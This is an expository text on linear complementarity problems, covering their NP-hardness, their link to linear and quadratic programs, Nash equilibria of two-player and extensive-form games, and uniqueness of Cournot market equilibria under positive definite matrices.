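# Equilibrium computation as a linear complementarity problem, and when LCP(M,q) can be solved in polynomial time

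## The linear complementarity problem and why it is hard in general

Given a square matrix M and a vector q, the linear complementarity problem LCP(M,q) asks for nonnegative vectors w and z such that w = Mz + q and, in each coordinate, at least one of the two is zero. Equilibrium conditions in economics and game theory tend to have this form. A good has a positive price only if none of it is left unsold, and a player uses a strategy only if no other strategy pays more. In both cases a quantity (the price or the strategy's probability) can be positive only when a slack (the unsold stock or the shortfall from the best payoff) is zero. If the slacks are linear functions of the quantities, finding the equilibrium means solving an LCP.

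Let M be an n-by-n matrix and q a vector with n entries. Then LCP(M,q) is the problem:

Find z ≥ 0 and w = Mz + q ≥ 0 with z_i w_i = 0 for every i.

The inequalities hold coordinate by coordinate. The last condition, complementarity, means that for each i at least one of z_i and w_i is zero. No product z_i w_i can be negative, so the single equation z·w = 0 is equivalent. Since z determines w, it is enough to find z. Some authors write LCP(q,M), and some put −M where this definition has M. Only the difference in sign matters, as the case n = 1 shows. There M is a single number m, and w = mz + q.

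- With m = 1 and q = −1, w = z − 1, and the only solution is z = 1.
- With m = −1 and q = −1, w = −z − 1 is negative for every z ≥ 0, so there is no solution.
- With m = −1 and q = 1, w = 1 − z, and there are two solutions, z = 0 and z = 1.
- With m = 0 and q = 0, every z ≥ 0 is a solution.

Pandit and Kulkarni (2016) note in *A linear complementarity based characterization of the weighted independence number* that an LCP of any size may have no solution, one, finitely many or infinitely many. Whether a solution exists, whether it is unique and whether it can be computed quickly are separate questions, and answering one need not help answer the others.

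### Trying every case

Take

```
M =  [ 2  1 ]      q =  [ −5 ]
     [ 1  2 ]           [ −6 ]
```

so that w₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ − 5 and w₂ = z₁ + 2z₂ − 6. Complementarity leaves four cases, one for each choice of which z_i may be positive. Wherever z_i may be positive, w_i has to be zero, which gives just enough equations to compute everything.

| z_i that may be positive | Equations | z | w | Result |
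|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | z₁ = 0, z₂ = 0 | (0, 0) | (−5, −6) | fails |
| z₁ only | w₁ = 0, z₂ = 0 | (5/2, 0) | (0, −7/2) | fails |
| z₂ only | z₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | (0, 3) | (−2, 0) | fails |
| both | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | (4/3, 7/3) | (0, 0) | works |

So z = (4/3, 7/3) is the only solution.

The method works for every LCP, but for some matrices the equations in a given case may not determine a single point. We then have to check whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, which is still easy. Pandit and Kulkarni state that z solves LCP(M,q) exactly when it satisfies at least one of 2^n systems of linear inequalities, one for each set S of coordinates in which z may be positive. The difficulty lies in choosing S. Without the complementarity condition, an LCP only requires finding a point that satisfies some linear inequalities.

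Checking every case is impractical for large n because there are 2^n of them. A computer can quickly check the roughly one million cases for n = 20, but n = 100 gives about 10^30, which would take about forty trillion years at a billion cases per second. A useful algorithm has to find the right S without checking them all.

### What counts as fast

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in n and L, where L, the input length, is the number of bits needed to write down M and q. The entries must be rational so that they can be written down. *Polynomially Bounded Algorithms for Some Classes of LCPs*, a chapter of Katta Murty's 1988 textbook on linear complementarity, counts about 1 + log₂(|a| + 1) bits for an integer a. By that count, the two-by-two example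 above has length 19. Doubling an entry adds only about one bit, so an algorithm whose running time doubles whenever an entry doubles is not polynomial, however small n is.

The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does LCP(M,q) have a solution?" is such a question, with the set S as the certificate, because given S, linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether the remaining inequalities have a solution. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other question in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial algorithm for one NP-complete question would therefore give polynomial algorithms for all of NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones but need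 not belong to NP.

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has a short certificate, and the coNP-complete questions are the hardest in it. One that is important for LCPs is whether M is a P-matrix, as Ma, Végh and Vladu (2026) recall in *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems*. A principal minor of M is the determinant of the submatrix left after keeping the same set of rows and columns, and M is a P-matrix if all its principal minors are positive. A single principal minor that is zero or negative proves that M is not a P-matrix, but proving that M is one seems to require checking exponentially many minors. We may therefore have to run an algorithm that works only for P-matrices without knowing whether M is one.

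### Linear and quadratic programs

Many LCPs are easy, and the most familiar easy ones are linear programs in disguise. Take the linear program

minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0.

Its dual is to maximize b·y subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0. Write s = c − Aᵀy for the slack in the dual constraints and t = Ax − b for the slack in the primal ones. Multiplying out gives

x·s + y·t = c·x − x·Aᵀy + y·Ax − b·y = c·x − b·y,

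because the two middle terms cancel. For feasible x and y the left side is a sum of nonnegative products, so the cost c·x can never fall below b·y. When the two are equal, both x and y are optimal. Strong duality, the central theorem of linear programming, supplies the converse: if the program has an optimal solution, then so does its dual, and the gap between them is zero. The optimality conditions are thus s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x·s + y·t = 0. This is LCP(M,q) with z = (x, y), w = (s, t) and

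```
M =  [ 0  −Aᵀ ]      q =  [  c ]
     [ A    0 ]           [ −b ]
```

The matrix is skew-symmetric (Mᵀ = −M), so z·Mz = 0 for every z. To write the problem of minimizing 3x subject to 2x ≥ 4 and x ≥ 0 as an LCP, set w₁ = 3 − 2y and w₂ = 2x − 4. The solution is x = 2 and y = 3/2, and the primal and dual objectives both equal 6. If a linear program is infeasible or unbounded, the corresponding LCP has no solution.

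A convex quadratic program adds a curved term to the cost: minimize c·x + ½ x·Qx under the same constraints, where Q is symmetric and x·Qx ≥ 0 for all x. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a minimum under inequality constraints, bring in one multiplier y_j for each constraint, a price for tightening it. They require the marginal cost of raising x_i, net of what the constraints are worth at those prices, to be nonnegative, and to be zero if x_i is positive. In symbols s = Qx + c − Aᵀy, with t as before, and the only change to M is that Q replaces the zero block at the top left:

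```
M =  [ Q  −Aᵀ ]      q =  [  c ]
     [ A    0 ]           [ −b ]
```

Here z·Mz = x·Qx, which is never negative, so M is positive semidefinite even though it is not symmetric. Convexity makes the conditions sufficient for a minimum. If Q had a direction of negative curvature, the conditions would still form an LCP, but some of its solutions might not be minima.

The two-by-two example is a program of this kind whose only constraint is x ≥ 0. Its LCP is the optimality condition for minimizing x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 5x₁ − 6x₂, and the minimum, −31/3, is at (4/3, 7/3), the solution found in the table.

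An algorithm for a special case of the LCP came before the general problem. In 1964 Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published a pivoting method that finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone). These equilibria are solutions of an LCP. Lemke extended the method beyond games in 1965. In 1968 Richard Cottle and George Dantzig treated linear programs, quadratic programs and two-player games as one problem, but this common format did not provide one fast algorithm for all three.

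### Subset sum inside an LCP

The one-variable LCP with w = 1 − z has exactly two solutions, z = 0 and z = 1. Combining n copies gives an LCP in which each z_i can independently be 0 or 1. A few more rows can then impose conditions on these variables, which is enough to encode a known NP-complete problem.

The problem is subset sum: given positive integers a₁, …, a_n and a target b, do some of the integers add up to exactly b? Add two variables u and v to the n switches and set

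- w_i = 1 − z_i for each i from 1 to n,
- w_u = a·z − b − u,
- w_v = b − a·z − v.

Since w_u and u are both nonnegative, a·z ≥ b. Since w_v and v are both nonnegative, a·z ≤ b. So a·z = b, which leaves u = v = 0, and the z_i equal to 1 pick out a subset with the right sum. In the other direction, any such subset gives a solution of the LCP. In matrix form, with e for the vector of ones,

```
M =  [ −I    0    0 ]      q =  [  e ]
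     [  aᵀ  −1    0 ]           [ −b ]
     [ −aᵀ   0   −1 ]           [  b ]
```

Here is the instance with integers 3, 5, 6 and target 8:

```
M =  [ −1   0   0   0   0 ]      q =  [  1 ]
     [  0  −1   0   0   0 ]           [  1 ]
     [  0   0  −1   0   0 ]           [  1 ]
     [  3   5   6  −1   0 ]           [ −8 ]
     [ −3  −5  −6   0  −1 ]           [  8 ]
```

The vector z = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which represents 3 + 5 = 8, gives w = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which is nonnegative and complementary to z. If the target is 7 instead, the LCP has no solution, because the only sums available from 3, 5 and 6 are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. The vector z = (1, 4/5, 0, 0, 0) still satisfies all the inequalities, with 3 + 4 = 7, but it violates complementarity because z₂ = 4/5 and w₂ = 1/5 are both positive.

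A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether an arbitrary LCP has a solution would therefore also decide subset sum in polynomial time. This decision problem is in NP, with S as the certificate, so it is NP-complete.

Subset sum, though, is hard only when the integers are long. If b is small, one can list all the totals up to b that the integers can reach, adding one integer at a time, in about n times b steps. Chung (1989), in *NP-completeness of the linear complementarity problem*, proved that the LCP question is NP-complete in the strong sense, which means that it stays hard even when every entry of M and q is small. The switches make this easy to believe, because they work with inequalities as well as equations. A row of the form w = g·z − h − u, with a fresh variable u, enforces any inequality g·z ≥ h. When the z_i are switches, a logical clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes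 z₁ − z₂ + z₃ ≥ 0. A formula made of such clauses therefore becomes an LCP with small entries, and deciding whether such a formula can be true is the standard NP-complete problem.

Sumita, Kakimura and Makino (2013), in *Sparse Linear Complementarity Problems*, showed that the LCP is strongly NP-hard even if every row of M has at most two nonzero entries. With at most one per row, it can be solved in linear time.

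This hardness result concerns the worst case of deciding whether a solution exists, so it is not evidence that the LCPs economists write down are hard. The construction also doesn't carry over to problems that always have a solution, such as those from two-player games, where any difficulty must lie in finding one.

### What is left to exploit

The proof in Murty's chapter uses a rescaled version of the matrix above, in which each z_i is either 0 or a_i, the row aᵀ becomes a row of ones, and the last two diagonal entries are −n. This makes M negative definite, meaning that z·Mz < 0 for every nonzero z. So LCPs with negative definite matrices are NP-hard, while those with positive semidefinite matrices, which come from convex quadratic programs, are solvable in polynomial time. The chapter explains the difference geometrically. If M is positive definite, the points where z·(Mz + q) ≤ 0 form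 a solid ellipsoid that touches the region where the inequalities hold only at the solution, so any point common to both is the solution. If M is negative definite, the points where z·(Mz + q) ≥ 0 form the ellipsoid, and it contains the whole region. Points in the region are then easy to find, but most are not solutions, because a solution has to lie on the ellipsoid's surface.

The vector q can also matter. If q ≥ 0, then z = 0 and w = q solve the problem for any M. Conditions on q alone can guarantee little more than this, because the problem is already NP-complete in the subset-sum construction, where q has a single negative entry, −b. *Handicap reduction for linear complementarity problems* (E.-Nagy and Végh, 2026) describes the exact boundary between polynomially solvable and hard LCPs as an open question. Whether a given equilibrium problem is polynomially solvable or hard depends on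 the structure of M, and sometimes on the signs in q.

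## Two-player games written as an LCP

For a two-player game, M consists of the two payoff tables and some zeros. The row player chooses one of m rows while the column player chooses one of n columns. If they choose row i and column j, the row player receives a_ij and the column player b_ij, so two m-by-n matrices, A and B, describe the game, which is called a bimatrix game. Each player may randomize using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, x for the rows or y for the columns. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy is a best response to the other's, meaning that no alternative has a higher expected payoff.

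### The best-response condition

When the column player uses y, row i has the expected payoff (Ay)_i. Let u be the largest of these m numbers. The mixed strategy x earns a weighted average of them, which we can write as

x·Ay = u − Σ x_i (u − (Ay)_i).

No term of the sum is negative, so x earns u exactly when every term is zero, which means that each row with positive probability earns u. As von Stengel points out in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021), checking this condition requires comparing only m rows, even though a best response must by definition do at least as well as infinitely many mixed strategies. The same holds for the column player, with (Bᵀx)_j as the expected payoff of column j and v as the largest of these.

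The equilibrium conditions need an inequality for every row, including the unused ones, because the rows a player mixes can all give the same payoff while an unused row gives more. In one of von Stengel's examples, the row player's payoffs are (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6) in the three rows. Against y = (1/2, 1/2), the top and bottom rows both give 3 but the middle row gives 7/2, so mixing the top and bottom rows is not a best response.

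The LCP formulation also requires linear payoffs. With two players, a pure strategy's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. With three players, it contains products of the two opponents' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are polynomial rather than linear and no longer form an LCP.

### Dividing by the payoffs

Suppose that every entry of A and B is positive. We lose nothing by this, because adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs changes no comparison that the player makes. Then u and v are positive too. With e for a vector of ones of whatever length fits, (x, y) is an equilibrium when

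- Ay ≤ ue, with equality in every row i that has x_i > 0,
- Bᵀx ≤ ve, with equality in every column j that has y_j > 0,
- x and y are nonnegative and each sums to 1.

These are nearly the conditions of an LCP, but the unknowns u and v stand where the constants of q should be. So divide the inequalities for the rows by u and those for the columns by v, and set y' = y/u and x' = x/v. Each player's probabilities end up divided by the opponent's payoff, because the row player's payoffs Ay contain the column player's probabilities. The result is

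- r = e − Ay' ≥ 0, x' ≥ 0, and x'_i r_i = 0 for every i,
- s = e − Bᵀx' ≥ 0, y' ≥ 0, and y'_j s_j = 0 for every j.

This is LCP(M,q) with z = (x', y'), w = (r, s) and

```
M =  [  0   −A ]      q =  [ e ]
     [ −Bᵀ   0 ]           [ e ]
```

The problem no longer requires probabilities to sum to 1, but we can restore this requirement at the end. The entries of x' sum to 1/v and those of y' sum to 1/u, so we can compute both payoffs from a solution, then multiply x' by v and y' by u to recover the probabilities.

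Every entry of q is 1, so z = 0 is a solution, but it isn't an equilibrium because a zero vector can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Game theorists call it the artificial equilibrium. In every other solution, both x' and y' are nonzero, because if y' = 0, then r = e and complementarity forces x' = 0, and similarly x' = 0 forces y' = 0. Whenever x'_i is positive, (Ay')_i equals 1, the maximum for any row, so row i is a best response to the rescaled y'. The nonzero solutions of the LCP therefore correspond one-to-one to the equilibria of the game.

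This LCP always has a trivial solution, whatever the game. Finding an equilibrium means finding a second solution, which Nash's theorem guarantees exists.

### A worked game

Take

```
A =  [ 3  1 ]      B =  [ 2  1 ]
     [ 1  2 ]           [ 1  3 ]
```

Both players do better if they match (first row with first column, or second with second), but they disagree about which match is better. With z = (x'₁, x'₂, y'₁, y'₂), the slacks are

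- w₁ = 1 − 3y'₁ − y'₂,
- w₂ = 1 − y'₁ − 2y'₂,
- w₃ = 1 − 2x'₁ − x'₂,
- w₄ = 1 − x'₁ − 3x'₂.

There are sixteen choices for the set of variables that may be positive, and four of them lead to solutions.

| x' | y' | w | x | y | Payoffs u, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | none | none | none |
| (1/2, 0) | (1/3, 0) | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3, 2 |
| (0, 1/3) | (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 2/3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2, 3 |
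| (2/5, 1/5) | (1/5, 2/5) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 5/3, 5/3 |

The last line comes from setting all four slacks to zero. The equations 3y'₁ + y'₂ = 1 and y'₁ + 2y'₂ = 1 give y' = (1/5, 2/5). Its entries sum to 3/5, so u = 5/3 and y = (1/3, 2/3). The other two equations give x' = (2/5, 1/5), whose entries also sum to 3/5, so v = 5/3 and x = (2/3, 1/3).

The remaining twelve cases fail. For example, if only x'₁ and y'₂ may be positive (first row, second column), then w₁ = 0 requires y'₂ = 1, which gives w₂ = −1. In the game, this negative slack means that the second row gives the row player a payoff of 2, while the first gives only 1.

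The two pure equilibria and the mixed one are isolated points. Halfway between the two pure equilibria, both players mix half and half, which is not an equilibrium. The solution set is therefore not convex, whereas the set of optimal solutions of a linear program always is. Von Stengel proves that every nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it uses. Adding the artificial solution gives the LCP an even number of solutions, which is four here.

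### Costs instead of payoffs

The artificial solution goes away if the tables hold costs and the players minimize. Let C and D be matrices of positive costs. The inequalities turn round: every row costs at least the minimum u, and the rows in use cost exactly u. Dividing as before gives Cy' ≥ e and Dᵀx' ≥ e, and hence

```
M =  [ 0   C ]      q =  [ −e ]
     [ Dᵀ  0 ]           [ −e ]
```

If x' were zero, the last n entries of w would be −1, and if y' were zero, the first m entries would be −1. Both cases violate w ≥ 0, so x' and y' are nonzero in every solution, and rescaling each to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium.

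To turn payoffs into positive costs, subtract them from a number larger than all of them. Subtracting the worked game from 4 gives

```
C =  [ 1  3 ]      D =  [ 2  3 ]
     [ 3  2 ]           [ 3  1 ]
```

and the LCP has exactly three solutions. For the mixed equilibrium, x' = (2/7, 1/7) and y' = (1/7, 2/7). Each sums to 3/7, so both players have a cost of 7/3, which is 4 − 5/3, and the probabilities are the same as before.

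The costs must be strictly positive. If some entry c_ij is zero or negative, then the best cost against column j is zero or negative, and we can't divide by it. Savani gives this reason for symmetric games in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, and it applies here too. Savani also notes that Lemke and Howson's original method used costs.

M is copositive, meaning that z·Mz ≥ 0 for every nonnegative z, because it has no negative entries. Copositivity matters for pivoting methods. M is not strictly copositive, because z·Mz = x'·(C + D)y' is zero whenever x' = 0 or y' = 0.

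### Keeping the payoffs as variables

Both rescaled LCPs rely on a shift that makes u and v positive. The shift does not affect the equilibria, but it does affect M. For the payoff version,

z·Mz = −x'·Ay' − y'·Bᵀx' = −x'·(A + B)y'.

If M is positive semidefinite, the right-hand side can't be negative for any x' and y', whatever their signs. Replacing x' by −x' reverses its sign, so it must be zero for all x' and y', which happens only if A + B = 0. But every entry of A + B is positive when all payoffs are, so the rescaled payoff LCP is never monotone, even if the original game was zero-sum. For example, suppose B = −A, with A from the worked game. Adding 4 to the column player's payoffs makes them positive without changing the equilibria, but every entry of A + B is then 4.

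We can avoid the shift if we leave u and v in the problem. Von Stengel (2002), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, obtains the conditions from linear programming duality. For a fixed y, the row player's best response solves the linear program of maximizing x·(Ay) over nonnegative x that sum to 1. The dual has a single variable u and asks for the smallest u that is at least as large as every (Ay)_i. At the optimum x and the slacks ue − Ay are complementary. Adding the column player's half gives

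- ue − Ay ≥ 0, complementary to x ≥ 0,
- ve − Bᵀx ≥ 0, complementary to y ≥ 0,
- e·x = 1 and e·y = 1, with no sign condition on u or v.

Von Stengel calls this a mixed LCP because it combines complementary pairs with equations and with variables that can have either sign. The 2025 paper *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* states the same conditions for bimatrix games. It uses duality in the same way for games whose strategies are positive semidefinite matrices instead of lists of probabilities.

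An LCP in the strict sense needs nonnegative variables. So write u = u₊ − u₋, with both parts nonnegative, and pair u₊ with the slack 1 − e·x and u₋ with the slack e·x − 1. The two slacks can only both be nonnegative if e·x = 1, and then both are zero, so complementarity puts no restriction on u₊ or u₋, and u can take any value. Do the same for v. With z = (x, y, u₊, u₋, v₊, v₋),

```
M =  [  0   −A   e  −e   0   0 ]      q =  [  0 ]
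     [ −Bᵀ   0   0   0   e  −e ]           [  0 ]
     [ −eᵀ   0   0   0   0   0 ]           [  1 ]
     [  eᵀ   0   0   0   0   0 ]           [ −1 ]
     [  0  −eᵀ   0   0   0   0 ]           [  1 ]
     [  0   eᵀ   0   0   0   0 ]           [ −1 ]
```

This formulation works for payoffs of any sign, and it has no artificial solution, because z = 0 violates the rows with −1. Adding the same amount to u₊ and u₋ leaves u unchanged, and likewise for v, so each equilibrium appears as infinitely many solutions that differ only in how they split u and v.

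In z·Mz the terms with u and v cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

z·Mz = −x·(A + B)y.

By the argument with −x, this LCP is monotone exactly when A + B = 0. Then M is skew-symmetric, as it is for linear programs, and the LCP is the optimality condition of the linear program in which the column player chooses y to minimize u, the most that the row player can earn. The dual is the row player's problem of maximizing their guaranteed payoff. Von Neumann and Dantzig noticed this connection in the late 1940s. With A from the worked game and B = −A, the only equilibrium has both players using (1/3, 2/3), with u = 5/3 and v = −5/3.

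If a game isn't zero-sum, then z·Mz < 0 for some z, however close A + B is to zero. Its LCP is therefore not monotone, though that alone doesn't make the game hard to solve.

### Symmetric games and imitation games

In a symmetric game, both players have the same strategies, and if the row player's payoff matrix is G, the column player's is Gᵀ. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same mixed strategy p, so a single vector of unknowns is enough to find one. When every entry of G is positive, the symmetric equilibria correspond to the nonzero solutions z of LCP(−G, e), where w = e − Gz. Dividing z by the sum of its entries gives p.

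Savani's example is the game of chicken, with

```
G =  [ 2  2 ]
     [ 4  1 ]
```

The only nonzero solution is z = (1/6, 1/3), so p = (1/3, 2/3) and each player's payoff is 2. Chicken also has two pure equilibria in which the players choose different actions. The small LCP omits them because they are not symmetric. To find them, we need the LCP with separate vectors x' and y'.

That larger LCP is itself the LCP of a symmetric game, with

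```
G =  [ 0   A ]
     [ Bᵀ  0 ]
```

In this game each player can choose either a row or a column of the original game. Two players who both choose rows, or both choose columns, get nothing. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker introduced this construction in 1950. In a symmetric equilibrium, a player has to be indifferent between the roles of row player and column player, which fixes the total probability of each. For example, the pure equilibrium of the worked game with payoffs 3 and 2 has the solution z = (1/2, 0, 1/3, 0), and dividing z by its sum 5/6 gives p = (3/5, 0, 2/5, 0). Choosing the first row then pays 3 times 2/5, and choosing the first column pays 2 times 3/5, which are both 6/5. To give an equilibrium of the original game, x' and y' have to be rescaled separately, because each must sum to 1 and p only sums to 1 as a whole.

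Finding a symmetric equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary bimatrix game. McLennan and Tourky (2008) proved the converse in *Imitation Games and Computation*. In an imitation game, one player, the mover, has any square payoff matrix G. The other, the imitator, gets 1 for choosing the same strategy as the mover and 0 otherwise, so the imitator's payoff matrix is the identity matrix.

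Let p be the imitator's mixed strategy in an equilibrium. The imitator uses only strategies that the mover uses, since any other would never match, and the mover uses only best responses to p. So every strategy that p uses is a best response to p, which makes (p, p) an equilibrium of the symmetric game with matrix G. Conversely, if (p, p) is an equilibrium of the symmetric game, the imitation game has an equilibrium in which the imitator plays p and the mover chooses with equal probability among the strategies that p uses. These strategies are all best responses to p, and they give the imitator equal chances of matching, so p is a best response for the imitator. In the imitation game made from chicken, the imitator plays (1/3, 2/3) and the mover plays (1/2, 1/2).

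Three problems are thus polynomial-time equivalent: finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game, finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game, and finding a nonzero solution of LCP(−G, q) when all entries of G and q are positive. Dividing each row by its entry of q reduces any positive q to e. The zero blocks in the bimatrix LCP therefore do not make it easier to solve. McLennan and Tourky call an LCP with positive G "monotone", but the term usually means that M is positive semidefinite.

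### Games played in stages

Many games consist of a series of moves, such as bids in an auction or bets in poker, and a tree is a natural way to describe them. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must choose the same way at all of them. This description is called the extensive form. We can use the LCPs above by listing every pure strategy and building A and B from the list, but the list can be exponentially long because a pure strategy specifies a move at each of the player's information sets. A player who receives one of 30 possible signals and then chooses between two moves has 2³⁰ pure strategies, about a billion, although there are only 60 moves in all.

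The sequence form replaces pure strategies with sequences, the lists of moves that a player makes on the way to a node. A player who sees one of 30 signals and then chooses between two moves has 61 sequences, counting the empty one. A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes. The method requires perfect recall, meaning that players remember their own earlier moves and everything they have learned.

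Von Stengel's 2002 survey has a small example. Player 1 chooses L or R. After R the game ends with payoffs 3 and 4. After L, player 2 chooses l or r, and then player 1, without knowing which, chooses S or T. The payoffs, player 1's first, are

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| T | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |

Player 1's sequences are the empty one, L, R, LS and LT. Player 2's are the empty one, l and r. The unknowns are the probabilities x and y that the players assign to their sequences, rather than the probabilities of pure strategies. They satisfy linear equations such as x_L + x_R = 1 and x_LS + x_LT = x_L, and the empty sequence has probability 1. If the unknowns were the probabilities of single moves, the expected payoff would contain products such as the probability of L times that of S. The variable x_LS replaces that product, so the payoff is again x·Ay. The matrix A has one row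 for each sequence of player 1, one column for each sequence of player 2, and zeros wherever a pair of sequences does not end the game.

The derivation with payoffs as variables goes through almost unchanged. Write the linear equations as Ex = d, where d is 1 followed by zeros, and similarly Fy = f for player 2. In place of the single number u there is now one u for each equation, and the slacks are Eᵀu − Ay. Apart from the entry for the empty sequence, each u measures the best that player 1 can still get from an information set onward, counting how likely player 2's moves are to lead there. At the equilibrium where player 1 chooses L, then S with probability 2/3, and player 2 chooses r with probability 2/3, all three values are 4:

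| Sequence of player 1 | Probability x | Ay | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 4 − 4 − 0 = 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 4 − 4 − 0 = 0 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| LS | 2/3 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| LT | 1/3 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Player 1's expected payoff is 4 and player 2's is 2/3. The LCP's solutions also include equilibria in which player 1 chooses R because player 2 would choose l with probability at least 2/3.

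In this tiny game the sequence form is no smaller than a table of strategies, since player 1 has only three strategies that differ in effect. It becomes smaller than the table as the tree grows, because the size of the LCP is proportional to the size of the tree. The terms in E and F cancel in z·Mz just as the vectors e did, so if the game is zero-sum, the LCP is again a linear program. Romanovskii proved this in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades.

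*Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) shows that Lemke's algorithm finds an equilibrium of a game that is not zero-sum from the small LCP given by the sequence form. The Lemke–Howson method does not apply, because it starts by singling out one pure strategy, and a pure strategy can involve several sequences. The sequence form only avoids the exponential growth in the size of the game's description, so the LCP can still take long to solve.

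Gambit, a free software package for computing equilibria, includes a program called gambit-lcp, which runs the Lemke–Howson method on a game given as two payoff tables. If the game is given as a tree, the program builds the sequence form and runs Lemke's algorithm. By default it computes with exact fractions. It can do this because linear equations determine the remaining variables once we know which ones are zero, so a game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Exact arithmetic is slow, and users can switch to floating-point numbers. According to the documentation, the Lemke–Howson method cannot reach every equilibrium of some games, and Gambit has a separate program that finds all the extreme points of the equilibrium set.

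## Positive definite matrices and P-matrices: existence and uniqueness of the solution

The game worked out in the last section has three equilibria, but many market models have exactly one, whatever the costs and demand. In an LCP, costs and demand usually enter through q, so such a model needs an M for which LCP(M,q) has exactly one solution for every q. Positive definite matrices, those with x·Mx > 0 for every nonzero x, have this property. They need not be symmetric.

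### Positive definite matrices

Suppose that z and z' both solve LCP(M,q), with slacks w and w'. Subtracting one equation from the other removes q and leaves w − w' = M(z − z'). Therefore

(z − z')·M(z − z') = (z − z')·(w − w') = −z·w' − z'·w ≤ 0.

Complementarity makes the products z·w and z'·w' zero, so the right side is minus a sum of nonnegative terms, which is at most zero. If M is positive definite, the left side is positive unless z = z', so the two solutions are the same.

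To show that a solution exists, take the quadratic program

minimize z·(Mz + q) subject to z ≥ 0 and Mz + q ≥ 0.

The objective is z·w. It can't be negative under these constraints, and it is zero exactly when z solves the LCP, so we need to show that the minimum is zero.

The LCP can have a solution only if some z ≥ 0 makes Mz + q nonnegative. By a standard theorem on linear inequalities, if no z ≥ 0 makes every entry of Mz positive, then there is a nonzero y ≥ 0 for which no entry of Mᵀy is positive. Such a y would give y·Mᵀy ≤ 0, but y·Mᵀy equals y·My, which is positive because M is positive definite. So some z ≥ 0 makes every entry of Mz positive, and replacing z by a large enough multiple makes Mz + q nonnegative.

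A quadratic function that is bounded below on a region defined by linear inequalities attains its minimum there. At the minimum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions supply a multiplier vector u ≥ 0 for the constraints Mz + q ≥ 0. They require the vector

s = w + Mᵀ(z − u)

to be nonnegative, with z_i s_i = 0 and u_i w_i = 0 for every i. Multiplying the i-th coordinate of Mᵀ(z − u) = s − w by z_i − u_i gives

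(z_i − u_i)(Mᵀ(z − u))_i = −z_i w_i − u_i s_i ≤ 0.

Summing these over i gives (z − u)·Mᵀ(z − u) ≤ 0, which implies z = u. Then z_i w_i = u_i w_i = 0, so z solves the LCP.

The proof is shorter when M is symmetric. The LCP is then the optimality condition for minimizing ½ z·Mz + q·z over z ≥ 0, and this function is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum there.

### Two firms choosing output

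In a Cournot market, firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the total quantity Q determines the price. Let the price be 10 − Q, and let two firms have unit costs 1 and 4 and outputs z₁ and z₂. Firm 1's profit is z₁(10 − z₁ − z₂ − 1), so an extra unit of output changes it at the rate 9 − 2z₁ − z₂. In equilibrium this rate can't be positive, and it must be zero if the firm produces anything. The same holds for firm 2, whose rate is 6 − z₁ − 2z₂. Let w₁ and w₂ be minus these rates, and the equilibrium conditions become LCP(M,q) with

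```
M =  [ 2  1 ]      q =  [ −9 ]
     [ 1  2 ]           [ −6 ]
```

Each firm's profit is concave in its own output, so these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Setting both slacks to zero gives z = (4, 1). The price is 5, and the profits are 16 and 1.

If firm 2's unit cost rises to 7, then q = (−9, −3), and the same two equations give z = (5, −1), which is not allowed because z₂ is negative. The solution is z = (9/2, 0) with w = (0, 3/2). Only firm 1 produces, the price is 11/2, and firm 2 would lose 3/2 on its first unit. The LCP determines which firms are active as well as how much they produce. The two-by-two example that opened the report is the same market with costs 5 and 4.

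M is positive definite because z·Mz = z₁² + z₂² + (z₁ + z₂)². With n firms, M has twos on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and it is still positive definite because z·Mz = Σzᵢ² + (Σzᵢ)². The unit costs appear only in q, so this market has exactly one equilibrium for any number of firms and any unit costs.

### The same argument, coordinate by coordinate

The uniqueness proof adds up n products and uses only the sign of the total, but each product is already zero or negative. If z and z' are two solutions and x = z − z', then

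x_i(Mx)_i = −z_i w'_i − z'_i w_i ≤ 0 for every i.

We say that M reverses the sign of a nonzero vector x if x_i(Mx)_i ≤ 0 for every i. If M reverses the sign of no nonzero vector, then LCP(M,q) has at most one solution. This condition requires at least one x_i(Mx)_i to be positive for every nonzero x, so it is weaker than positive definiteness, which requires their sum to be positive.

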